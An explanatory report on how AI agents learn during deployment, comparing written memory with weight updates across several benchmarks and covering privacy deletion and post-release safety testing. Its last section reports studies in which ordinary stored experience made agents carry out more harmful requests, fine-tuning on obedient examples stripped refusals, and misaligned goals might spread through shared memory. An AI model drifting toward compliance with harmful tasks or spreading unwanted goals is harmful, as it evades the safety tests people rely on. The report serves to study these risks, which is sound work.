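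Researchers measure adaptation by changing the task partway through and tracking how far performance falls and how quickly it recovers. Suppose the company now switches its amounts from cents to dollars. The reset agent often forgot to divide by 100, so it does much better once it no longer has to.

| Revenue questions | With memory | Reset | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversion | 75% | 40% | +35 |
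| First ten afterwards | 20% | 80% | −60 |
| Next ten | 85% | 80% | +5 |

The agent with memory recovers to a higher score than it had before, but nearly all of the increase is because the questions are easier. Researchers who still used the old 40% baseline would report a gain of 45 points instead of 5.

### Continual Learning Bench

Earlier tests had moved from single tasks to sequences of tasks. *LifelongAgentBench* (2025) used related tasks with databases, operating systems and knowledge graphs. *SWE-Bench-CL* (2025) grouped real software problems by project and proposed measures of transfer and forgetting.

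Continual Learning Bench, released in June 2026, covers software engineering, radio monitoring, disease forecasting, database questions, poker and sales forecasting. Each task has a hidden structure that a model could not know from its training but could discover as it works. For each task, two or three experts in the field checked that it was realistic and that experience should help.

The database task closely resembles the sales example. An agent answers 40 questions about product reviews in a database with obscure table and column names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share it leaves unused. Halfway through the task, the table names and column formats change.

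Asawa and colleagues ran each system five times per task, often with the questions in a different order. The table shows average normalised gain over all six tasks, with 95% confidence intervals, and the cost of a full run.

| How the system kept its experience | Model | Normalised gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, with automatic summaries | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
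| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves facts | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Its own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| ACE playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| Its own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

The paper concludes that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. That is true of notes and ACE, but with GPT-5.4, Mem0 had the same gain as the full history at the same cost. The tasks also suit full histories because they are short enough for most of the history to fit in the context window.

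A large gain can also come from a poor baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with notes had a gain of 18.2%, but its reward was only 3.5% measured against a common reference, the reset version of GPT-5.4. In the database task, the best system's reset version often scored zero, so memory helped mainly by preventing complete failures. No system learned much in the disease task. The experts thought its structure was learnable, but the systems seemed to follow misleading correlations.

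Asawa and colleagues also split the gain at each change in a task into two parts. Stability is the gain on the first question after the change, when the agent can rely only on what it learned earlier. Plasticity is the gain on the questions that follow. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was most stable with notes, but it adapted faster with its full history. ACE showed almost no stability, so most of its gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

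IT之家 reports that Anthropic's memory tests on database questions used this benchmark's database task. The gain was 0.183 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.189 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. If the maximum reward is 1, both models had a normalised gain of 53%. This is much higher than the 25.4% above, but it covers only one of the six tasks, and memory had already helped a lot on that task, where Claude Code with the older Sonnet 4.6 had a normalised gain of 43.6%.

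Experience also usually helped in two other benchmarks. *SCLATE* (2026) simulated 30 workdays with ten models, and every memory set-up beat the same harness without memory. But when a harness already had its own memory system, adding a separate one lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases. In *ContinualSkillBench*, which has 100 linked tasks in each of five fields, working through the tasks in order generally helped, but how much it helped varied widely between models and fields.

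### What the order of tasks reveals

If an agent's tasks are unrelated, such as totaling revenue, checking a contract and repairing a web page, it may score the same with a good memory as with a useless one. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses streams built so that later tasks can reuse partial solutions, evidence or workflows from earlier ones, and compares them with ordinary streams, which do not guarantee any reuse.

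In a controlled stream, the sales agent might first find the unit of the amount column, then identify refunded orders, and then calculate revenue after refunds. An agent that kept the first two results could combine them to calculate the revenue. If it failed, the researchers would know which results it had needed and could check whether it had stored and retrieved them.

Shu and colleagues tested memory designs on coding, research and language tasks. The designs were hard to tell apart on ordinary streams of tasks, but showed clearer differences in plasticity on controlled streams. On ordinary streams and held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents worse. Controlled streams are therefore better for comparing how well memories support reuse, but they can exaggerate how useful a memory will be in a job where little repeats. Developers need to test on both kinds of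 stream, because a memory that helps when its entries are relevant may make an agent worse when they are not.

Shu and colleagues conclude that memory designs need a better balance between plasticity and stable reuse. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) measures this trade-off. GEPA, which keeps rewriting one prompt for all tasks, raised scores on the group of tasks it was working on by an average of 6.2 points but had a stability loss of 4.3 points across groups. ReasoningBank gained 3.3 points and lost 1.9. It loads a lesson only when a new task resembles the one the lesson came from, so each lesson is less likely to help or harm other tasks.

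### Continual-ARC

Fresh versions of old tasks make it harder to succeed by copying an answer. In Continual-ARC, each of the 25 puzzles comes up eight times, always with a new grid. A demonstration or a wrong answer costs one point, with at most eight of each, and a puzzle the agent fails to solve costs all 16. The score is the average share of this budget that the agent spends, U. Lenton and colleagues calculate the share learned as

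L = (U₀ − U) / (U₀ − U*)

where U₀ is the spending of the reset agent and U* that of a perfect memory, which pays for a puzzle only the first time. If the reset agent spends 24% of the budget, a perfect memory 4% and the agent being tested 14%, L is 10/20, or 50%.

After the 200 rounds, the researchers stop each agent from learning and give it two more tests. One has new grids for the 25 familiar puzzles, and the other has 100 puzzles the agent has never seen. The table shows how much less each agent spent on the familiar puzzles than its reset version did.

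| What the agent could reuse | Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever it chose to save in the harness | −1% | 25% |
| What it saved with expert guidance | 3% | 74% |
| Every demonstration it had bought | 37% | 44% |
| Programs checked against the demonstrations | 65% | 81% |

In the third row, a simple program stores the demonstrations instead of lessons and shows them again for free when the puzzle returns. With both models, this beat what the agents chose to save without guidance. GLM's harness held it back by seldom showing it the rules it had saved.

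The stronger GPT-6 Luna did no better at first, with no measurable saving from memory in any of three harnesses. When Lenton and colleagues told it to store anything that might help, memory brought a 42% saving in one harness and no measurable saving in the other two. With expert guidance, the saving was 62% to 72% in all three. The harnesses could therefore store and return useful memories, but the agents did not work out what to store. The guidance was to write a program for each puzzle, check it against the demonstrations and reuse it, so the experts had supplied part of the solution.

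None of these memories helped measurably on the unseen puzzles, although the two sets of puzzles share many basic operations. Training Qwen's weights, however, cut its spending on the unseen puzzles by 29%.

The poor results may partly reflect a fault in the test. Some optional skills in the main harness, including one for refining its memory, did not load. The puzzles are also deliberately unlike real work tasks, and agents may be better at judging what to save about a sales database.

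### What the Continual Learning Exam measured

The Continual Learning Exam uses more realistic work. Each of its 120 tasks has five levels, and an agent has to pass one level to reach the next. In one task, a chip engineer compares two versions of a processor design, then diagnoses a bug, adapts a fix, checks the chip's security and writes a notice for customers. Levels average about 27 requirements, and the agent must meet all of them to pass.

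The researchers ran the whole exam twice with each system. In the first run, an agent could submit work once per level. In the second, an agent that failed was told which broad category of requirement it had missed and could try once more.

| System | Levels passed, one try | Cost | Levels passed, up to two tries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 42.2% | $411 | 47.7% | $721 |
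| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 27.0% | $221 | 40.2% | $506 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol in Codex | 27.8% | $168 | 33.2% | $211 |
| Qwen3.8-Max in Hermes-Agent | 25.7% | $119 | 26.7% | $135 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenClaw | 11.3% | $32 | 10.0% | $48 |

The median improvement across 17 systems was 5.3 points. Claude Opus 5 passed 33 more levels for an extra $310, or about $9 per additional level, compared with $1.60 per level in the first run. Qwen3.8-Max passed more of the early levels on its second try but no more of the last two.

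These improvements reflect the combined effect of feedback and a second attempt. They do not measure how much the agents learned from earlier tasks, because the agents kept their memory in both runs. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that isolating the effect of earlier tasks would take a matched run in which the harness resets before each task.

The drop from level to level also doesn't show that agents failed to learn. Claude Opus 5 passed the first level in 86% of tasks and all five in 23%, but an agent with a 75% chance of passing every level would finish a similar share of tasks (0.75⁵, or 24%). In tasks where Opus reached the level, it passed the second level 66% of the time, the third 69%, the fourth 85% and the fifth 70%. Later levels have more requirements, which should lower these rates. But agents reach later levels only in tasks they are good at, which should raise the rates,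 and learning could raise them too. Separating these three effects requires a reset run.

### Gains that may not be learning

Extra computation can be mistaken for learning, because an agent with memory often reads more text and makes more model calls than its reset version. Either could improve its answers even if its notes were useless. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) compares every method with the average of five runs without memory, which reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove the effect of any model calls a method adds. The harness also affects scores. Without memory, Qwen solved 31 of Continual-ARC's 100 unseen puzzles in a basic loop but only 18 in the main harness, so comparing the main harness with memory to the basic loop could hide a real benefit of memory.

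Agents can do well on repeated tasks by copying earlier answers, which was a weakness of the banking tests by Tablan and colleagues. *AdMem* (2026) also reports rounds in which agents repeat all the same tasks with their memory intact. Using new versions of the tasks helps, though Continual-ARC's stored demonstrations saved a lot on new grids without any general lesson. Only unseen tasks can test whether experience helps beyond the tasks it came from.

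Strong models have less room to improve. A model that rises from 90% to 95% gains fewer points than one that rises from 50% to 60%, but it removes half of its errors, while the other removes a fifth. Normalised gain accounts for this, but it becomes unstable near the maximum. If a model starts at 95% on 40 questions, one more correct answer counts as half of the available room. Lenton and colleagues warn of a similar problem with spending, where a fall from 2% of the budget to 1% also counts as a saving of half. Readers need to see the original scores beside the normalised ones.

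A short test can end while memory is still helping. The self-managed memories that Zhang and colleagues tested began to decline only after 32 to 128 updates, so a test of 40 questions, like the database task, might have recorded only the rise. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge their sequences are shorter than real deployments but say longer ones would cost more and be harder to validate.

A successful memory can also stop an agent from improving further. In *Agentic Computational Algebra* (2026), an agent solved two series of 20 related systems of equations. The total cost was lower with memory than without it, but the cost fell quickly at first, then levelled off well above that of the best known method. The agent's notes increasingly contained instructions to repeat the procedure that already worked. Comparing the agent only with the reset baseline would have shown a success, but not that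 a better method existed.

Many of the tests also come from companies with an interest in the result. Anthropic tested its own models, and Tablan and colleagues tested their company's memory system. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, 2026), a technical report by the developer RELAI, found that repeated improvements to an agent added up only when the process guarded against breaking what already worked. Such results can be correct, but developers choose the tasks, the settings and what to publish. Lenton, whose employer also builds agent systems, offers a partial remedy. His group checks outside submissions to Continual-ARC on 50 private puzzle rules, so nobody can prepare a memory for them in advance.

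### A fair comparison

A fair test of a memory system needs at least four runs with the same model, harness, tasks and limits on computation. The scores here are invented.

| Run | What later sessions can read | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | Nothing from earlier sessions | 50% |
| Raw trajectories | The full record of earlier sessions, loaded or searched | 72% |
| Memory being tested | The notes the system wrote | 70% |
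| Correct notes | Notes by someone who knows the hidden rules | 90% |

This memory scores 20 points higher than the reset run, which its developer could truthfully advertise, but slightly lower than the raw trajectories, so writing and organising notes added nothing to the score. The notes might still be worth having if they take much less compute to read, provided that the developer counts the compute used to write them. The last row shows that better notes could add another 20 points with the same model. If the score with correct notes had also been 70%, the limit would more likely have been the model's ability to use them.

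The tasks should include new versions of old ones, entirely new ones, and at least one unannounced change. The sequence should continue well past the point where scores first level off, and researchers should repeat it in several orders, because a lucky early discovery can help with every later task. For the sales agent, that might mean several hundred questions, with the conversion to dollars partway through and a few questions about a table it has never opened.

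## Memory compared with weight updates

Comparing an agent with a reset baseline can show that it learned from experience, but not whether it would have learned more from written text or from further training. In experiments that gave both methods the same experience, text usually worked better when the right action depended on the situation, and training worked better for things that recur in the same form. Both methods change the agent after its developer has tested it for safety.

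### Eight practical differences

| | Written memory | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of learning | The next session can use a new note | Someone has to train and test the model first |
| Unfamiliar cases | The model has to work them out from the text | The change can spread to cases nobody wrote about, for better or worse |
| Cost per use | The model reads the text every time | Little or nothing extra |
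| Capacity | The store can keep growing, but only what fits in the context window counts | The number of weights sets a limit |
| Inspection | People can read it | People have to infer it from tests |
| Rollback | One entry or the whole store | A whole version of the model or adapter |
| Deletion | Remove the entry and everything copied from it | Usually train again without the data |
| Moving to a new model | The text carries over | Training starts again |

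Whether a note or a trained adapter is cheaper depends on how often the agent needs the knowledge and how long it stays true. Suppose a note costs one cent to write and adds a tenth of a cent to every task that loads it, while training and testing an adapter costs $50 and adds nothing per task. Training becomes cheaper after about 50,000 such tasks. If the sales company converts its column to dollars before then, it won't have recovered the $50, whereas correcting the note costs only another cent.

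Weights are also limited in how much they can store. Marek and colleagues estimated a capacity of two to four bits per parameter, so a model with nine billion parameters would hold 2.3 to 4.5 gigabytes in total, and its original training may already have used much of that. A text store has no such limit, but a fact stored there has no effect unless the harness loads it.

### Is memory only a memo?

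In *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026), Xu, Dai and Zhang argue that an agent with a memory store resembles a person with a diary, who has the lesson only while consulting it. They think companies were right to ship such systems, because text is easy to check and undo. Their objection is to treating a growing store as if the model itself were learning. The argument runs as follows:

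1. Without its notes, a frozen model can do no more in its thousandth session than in its first.
2. A store therefore helps only when the harness supplies something useful from it.
3. In some fields, the model cannot reliably work out new combinations from the examples it reads.
4. In those fields, a store of examples has to cover most combinations one by one, while training can find the rule behind them.
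5. An agent that needs lasting skill in such a field therefore needs a way to change its weights.

The first two steps follow from the definition of a frozen model. The dispute is about the third and fourth, for which Xu and colleagues give a proof.

Suppose a shop has k discount codes and customers can combine any two. There are N = k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and the store holds worked examples of n of them. The model is right on every stored pair and on at most a share ā of the others, so its overall accuracy is at most

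n/N + (1 − n/N)ā

To reach a target accuracy t, the store needs

n ≥ N(t − ā)/(1 − ā)

With 100 codes there are 4,950 pairs. If ā is 60% and the target is 90%, the store needs at least 3,713 examples. With 200 codes it needs at least 14,925. The number of examples needed for training depends instead on how complicated the rule is. If the shop simply adds the two discounts and caps the total at 40%, training may not need more examples for 200 codes than for 100.

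A note stating the rule, such as "add the discounts, up to 40%", might raise ā above 90%, in which case the formula sets no minimum. Xu and colleagues accept this, and also that longer context windows, better retrieval and a model's own ability to infer rules from examples can raise ā. Their conclusion therefore holds only where someone has measured ā and found it too low, and they report no such measurement for a deployed agent. The comparison also favors training, because it assumes that the learner can find the rule and counts only the examples needed, not any damage to older abilities.

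Another reply is that notes do change what an agent does, as the new revenue skill did in the earlier example based on Memento-Skills. Xu and colleagues agree that the combined system improves, sometimes substantially, but they use "internalised" only for what remains when the note is missing. If a company always runs its agent with the same harness, this distinction may make little practical difference while retrieval works. It matters when the harness fails to find the note, or when the agent has learned something that nobody can put into words.

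They propose a test of their claim about performance. Agents would meet concepts one at a time over many sessions and then face new combinations of them. Researchers would compare retrieved examples, written rules, weight updates and a hybrid, giving each the same amount of experience and computation. If a frozen model with memory consistently did as well as one that could update its weights, the claim would fail in that field. Nobody has yet run the test on a leading model, and the existing evidence is mixed. They cite work by Yao and colleagues in which reflections stored in weights beat the same kind of reflections stored as text, especially on unfamiliar types of question, but they also cite work that favours retrieval.

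### The same experience in both places

Comparisons of memory and training often give the two methods different tasks or data. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested both on the same 109 tasks in the same orders. The tasks involved repairing one software project, managing files through apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory, and fixing queries to one database. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, made 16 attempts at each new task before learning anything from it, so its score depended on what it had learned from earlier tasks.

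In the memory condition, the harness added records of earlier successful attempts to the context window until they filled a set allowance. In the weight-update condition, reinforcement learning updated a small adapter after each round of attempts. The table shows success rates averaged over five task orders.

| | Software | Files | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
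| Weights only | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Memory only | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Both | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

Memory raised scores by about 21 points and weight updates by about 8. Using both was best on average, but only 2.2 points better than memory alone, which is not much more than the uncertainty in either figure. Training with self-distillation instead of reinforcement learning lowered the average to 27.1%. The streams were short, with 21 to 44 tasks each, which suits memory because it can help from the second task on. Weight updates did as well as memory only on the database stream, which was the longest.

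The agents' records show that memory can reduce checking. Agents that had read earlier attempts explored less, which usually helped because they already knew the environment. On the database tasks, however, they increasingly submitted an answer without running a single query to check it. On the last task of one stream, none of the 16 attempts with memory ran a query, while every attempt by the untrained agent and the one trained by reinforcement learning did. All of these attempts failed because the grader expected the rows in an order that the task had not specified. Adding reinforcement learning to memory restored much of the checking. An agent that has read many successful revenue reports might likewise stop comparing orders with invoices and miss the change to dollars.

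Wu, Ding and Huang suggest in *Not All Experience Belongs in the Weights* (2026) that comparisons of memory with weight updates disagree because each trajectory contains several kinds of knowledge. They split the experience of agents that operate phone apps into four kinds and tried each kind both as notes and as training data. Before any training, they also measured how often an item came up again in unrelated tasks in the same app (recurrence) and how much less reliable it became when the app's state only roughly matched the original (dependence on the situation).

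| Kind of experience | Recurrence | Dependence on the situation | Better place | Advantage in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where a button or field is | 0.39 | 0.10 | Weights | 4.9 points |
| An action that failed, with one that worked | 0.45 | 0.53 | Weights | 1.5 points |
| What must be true before an action works | 0.32 | 0.56 | Memory | 4.1 points |
| A short series of steps | 0.05 | 0.66 | Memory | 4.2 points |

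These figures are averages over three models with seven or eight billion parameters, tested on a simulated phone. The pattern held on a second set of apps, though the advantage for failed actions was often too small to distinguish from chance. A simple rule based on the two properties chose the better place in all 24 combinations of model, environment and kind of experience, including those with model families it had not been fitted to.

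Storing each kind of experience in either memory or the weights, whichever worked better for that kind, raised the average success rate on the simulated phone from about 19% to 33%. The rate was 29% when everything went into memory and 28% when everything went into the weights. Training on whole successful trajectories, the usual method, reached 20%.

Neither property covers how long an item stays true. The note about cents comes up in many unrelated questions, which would favour the weights, but one conversion makes it false. Wu and colleagues tested this by training a model on one version of some apps and then changing the apps. The outdated training lowered success by 8.4 points, while giving an untrained model notes about the new version raised it by 3.3 points. With the same notes, the outdated model did 2.7 to 12.7 points worse than the untrained one. The notes could not fully override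 the training, and they had the least influence on the items that had recurred most.

A robot experiment produced the widest gap between the two methods. In *Externalise the Memory* (Tu, 2026), a model had to move a simulated robot arm to within five centimetres of a cube. A teacher model with a memory of past attempts supplied the training data. Training other copies of the model on the teacher's behaviour and the gist of its lessons raised success by only one percentage point compared with training on its actions alone. Giving one of the trained models the teacher's memory raised success by 34 percentage points without changing its weights. With the same memory and no extra training, the original model reached 48%, close to the teacher's 49.3%.

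Tu suggests that training picked up the average correction, such as always reaching a little less far, while memory supplied the correction for a particular position. But the training was small, and networks can learn rules that depend on the situation when they have enough examples. The memory also included pictures of earlier attempts, while the training targets contained the lessons only as text. Tu preregistered the hypotheses and concluded that the test was too small to rule out a useful effect of training. On a harder task, memory's advantage was six points and could have been due to chance.

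### Text that outlasts the model

Letta, a company that sells software for managing agents' memory, takes the opposite view to Xu and colleagues. It argues that the text in which agents record what they learn will become more valuable than any one model's weights, because companies replace their models every few months and can keep the text when they do. Letta has a commercial interest in this prediction, but its practical arguments are reasonable. People can read the text, compare versions and delete mistakes. The text can also draw on detailed comments from users, while reinforcement learning often uses a single score per attempt.

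Wu and colleagues' results support the claim about moving between models. When they replaced an 8-billion-parameter model with a 32-billion-parameter one, step-by-step notes from the smaller model's experience raised the larger model's success by 3.2 points, while training the larger model on the same experience lowered it by 1.4 points. They also found that training on another model's behaviour hurt most when the two models would have acted differently in the same situation. Reading about that behaviour did not have this effect.

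Notes can still lose value when a company upgrades its model. Across pairs of models, notes raised scores by 11.3 points where the model that wrote them could solve many tasks that the model reading them could not, and by only 0.2 points where there was little such difference. A better model may already know most general advice about databases, which would make those notes redundant, but it would still need notes for facts that general training doesn't cover, such as that one company's amounts are in cents.

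Letta disagrees with Xu and colleagues less about design than about what to call learning. Letta expects developers to eventually train models on accumulated text to save space and reduce computing costs. Xu and colleagues want agents to keep using external memory for anything private, temporary or likely to change. The main practical difference is whether a company should treat the text or the trained weights as the original. A company that keeps the text can train each new model on it instead of collecting the experience again, which it would have to do if it had kept only the weights.

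### Moving memory into weights

Hybrid designs store new experience as text and later train the model on part of it. Dorovatas and colleagues developed one such design at an October 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. It combines the model with a working memory for the current task and a long-term memory. During occasional quiet periods, the system replays the accumulated contents of long-term memory, trains the model on what seems generally useful, and tidies or discards the rest. The training is meant to improve the model's general abilities, not to make it memorise every entry.

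The usual training method is distillation. As in the self-distillation experiments, a student learns to act like a teacher that has extra text to read, in this case the stored lessons. After training, the sales agent would divide by 100 without needing the note.

*ENGRAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system that groups records of successful demonstrations by skill and trains an adapter on them. For each skill, it then compares the trained model without the records against the original model with them, using held-out examples. It removes the records from the searchable store only if the trained model scores well enough, both in absolute terms and relative to the original.

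Three of five skills passed a test on questions that combine several facts. Yang and colleagues then compared ways of removing records from search after the same training. The score measures how closely an answer's wording matches that of the correct answer.

| After training | Searchable records | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all records | 600 | 71.1 |
| Remove records at once | 13 | 66.8 |
| Remove records at random | 269 | 67.6 |
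| Remove records for skills that passed the test | 269 | 70.9 |

The test made it possible to remove more than half of the records with almost no loss. Removing nearly all of them right after training lowered performance by 4.3 points, so finishing the training did not guarantee that the model had learned what the records contained.

On household tasks, the full system succeeded 90.3% of the time, compared with 82.1% for the original model with memory and 85.1% for a trained model without memory. The full system read 43% fewer tokens per task than the original model with memory but took longer, at 66 seconds instead of 44. On short factual questions, it was both faster and more accurate.

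*Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) describes a quicker hybrid of memory and weight updates. When the working context reaches a set length, the model turns it into questions and answers, and the system trains a small set of extra weights on them. The model uses those weights for later actions in the same run. Frequent updates can lose details too early, while infrequent updates make prompts longer and more expensive.

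The old problems return when a system repeatedly trains on lessons from its own attempts. In *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* (2026), Chen, Yang and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter model research questions on the web, turned its attempts into lessons, and trained it to act as if it had read them. The trained model then produced the next round of attempts. When the lessons were about particular cases, performance rose in the first round but later fell below the original model's.

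Much of the content in those lessons was useless elsewhere. In a sample, 74% included particular web addresses or domains, and 94% included names or phrases from one question. Only 4% stated a reusable strategy, compared with 84% of the lessons written when the researchers asked for general ones. General lessons lasted longer but did not always prevent the decline.

The student's behavior also depended on how the teacher used the lessons. When the teacher read the same lessons throughout a task, the student it trained was answering before it had gathered evidence 64% of the time by the third round. This never happened when a model selected lessons for each step. Advice on planning a search is useful at the start, but it can mislead an agent that should be checking what it has found.

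Chen and colleagues also found that training on the teacher's complete attempts was more stable than having the teacher correct the student's own attempts. This conflicts with the earlier evidence that training on a model's own answers does less damage, so a method that works well for one round of training can be a poor choice for ten. Complete attempts may be more stable because they show how to avoid a problem, whereas once a long web search has gone wrong, the teacher can correct only the next few steps.

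*ENGRAM*'s large experiments trained the model only once, so they do not show whether a skill would survive several later updates. The system keeps an approved adapter for each skill, which reduces the risk of overwriting, but it must then choose the right adapter for every request. *EvolveR* (2025) reports that an attempt to train a 3-billion-parameter model directly on the principles it retrieved ran into noise, and suggests first having another model judge which principles are relevant. Distillation can therefore bring back catastrophic forgetting and copy a memory store's errors into the weights.

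### Undoing changes and deleting data

A developer who keeps earlier versions of the weights can undo an update. Letta says that modern models are too large to store a full copy for every piece of knowledge, but adapters are small enough to make this practical. Restoring an old adapter discards everything the model learned afterwards, including what was useful. In a text store, a developer can remove one bad entry and keep the rest.

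Deleting personal data is harder than undoing a mistake, because the data must also be removed from backups. Suppose a customer tells the sales agent that she is late paying because of an illness, and later asks the company to delete that information. The agent's note may be the easiest copy to find, but others may exist in the session transcript, a weekly summary, a shared file and the notes of the agent that took over her account. If the company has trained an adapter on those notes, deleting every text file still leaves whatever the adapter learned.

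Yang and colleagues say that removing records from their searchable store does not erase information from the weights. The removed records also stay in an archive. To be confident that Ana's information is gone, the company would have to discard the adapter and train a new one without her data, which it can do only if it knows which records went into which adapter. Training one shared model on many customers' experience makes the problem worse, because the model might reveal one customer's data to another.

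Personal data also builds up as agents replace one another. An agent that inherits notes may know things a customer told its predecessor years ago, for a purpose that no longer exists, whereas one that forgets everything between sessions protects privacy without being designed to. If the company switches to another provider's model, it may send that provider the same notes. In their survey of agents with lasting memory, Ding and colleagues propose that deleting an entry should also delete everything derived from it, and that an entry's audience should never widen by accident. They found that research focuses more on storing and retrieving information than on controlling or removing it.

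The simplest protection is to store less. The sales agent needs to know that Ana has until the end of the month to pay, but not that she is ill. Xu and colleagues recommend keeping information about individual users in separate, limited stores rather than in shared weights. They also recommend recording the source of each training example, because a planted note is harder to find and remove once it reaches the weights than when it is in a text file.

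### Safety after release

Developers do most safety tests before release, usually with an empty memory. An agent that starts each task from the same state will keep roughly the behaviour they tested, as long as its instructions and tools stay the same. This no longer holds once earlier sessions can influence later ones. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue against assessing AI systems at release as if they will not change afterwards, and they apply this criticism to existing memory features too.

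The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* distinguishes more sharply between weights and text. A model that updates its weights in use is, after six months, no longer the model that testers evaluated. If a retrieved document causes harm, someone can delete it. This is an advantage of text, but only if there is a harmful document to find.

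Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found that memory can make an agent less safe even when every entry comes from a harmless task. They gave seven models experience from ordinary web or household tasks, left the weights unchanged, and asked the agents to do harmful things. All seven carried out more of the harmful requests than before. The table shows results for five of the models on a test of harmful browser tasks. For the last column, the researchers replaced the experience with extra text in the instructions to check whether a longer prompt alone would have the same effect.

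| Model | No experience | With experience | Longer instructions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The longer instructions had little effect, so the content of the experience caused most of the increase. Zhao and colleagues read cases in which an agent had switched from safe to unsafe behaviour and found that the retrieved notes were mostly ordinary directions for tasks, such as opening something and placing an object inside. The notes contained no bad advice, but they gave the agent many examples of completing tasks and none of refusing. Retrieving more entries strengthened the effect.

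Part of the increase reflects skill rather than willingness. In some cases the notes only helped an agent format its actions correctly, so it could finish a harmful task it had previously tried and failed to complete. This accounted for 5% of the cases with GPT-4o in the browser test and about a quarter in the household test. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist the effect better.

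The harmful behaviour rose early and did not return to its original level. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline. Adding experience of refusing harmful requests reduced the problem but also made the agents refuse harmless ones. A developer who tests only with harmful requests could therefore mistake an agent that refuses too much for a safe one.

Weight updates can also do this kind of damage. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, training on ten examples of an obedient identity completely removed a Llama 2 model's refusals, a much larger change than any in the table. But those examples were designed to make the model obey, while Zhao and colleagues' notes came from everyday work, so the two results do not show which route is riskier in normal use.

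Readable memory helps most with problems visible in the text. A reviewer can find a false claim, a customer's private details or an instruction to ignore a rule, and can trace a bad action to the notes the agent had loaded. Reading is much less useful when the danger comes from many notes, each reasonable on its own, that together make the agent more ready to act. To detect this effect, a developer has to run the agent with its memory loaded and compare its behaviour with the reset baseline.

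Memory could also spread an unwanted goal. In *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Redwood Research warns that such a goal might first appear long after release and then reach other copies of a model through shared memory or continued training. Tests at the end of the original training would miss it. Redwood Research suggests that training models to be honest and developing methods for looking inside them could help prevent or detect the spread. Unlike the decline in refusals, this spread has not been measured.

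Zhao and colleagues saw the change early, so it would make sense for developers to test an agent with a realistic memory before release and again after its first few dozen tasks, rather than waiting months. They should also retest it after any event that can change its behaviour widely, such as a weight update, a new model reading the old notes, a major rewrite of the memory, or access to another team's store. The tests should include harmful requests, harmless requests that look suspicious, and routine tasks where the agent should check something before it acts.

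This testing can cost more with written memory than with weight updates. If 5,000 customers share one updated model, the developer can test that version once for all of them, as Cursor does with automatic tests before each release. If each customer's agent has its own memory, there are 5,000 combinations of model and memory to test, and each keeps changing. The developer could run a short automatic test on every memory store and a full test on a sample, favoring stores that have grown quickly or that many agents read.
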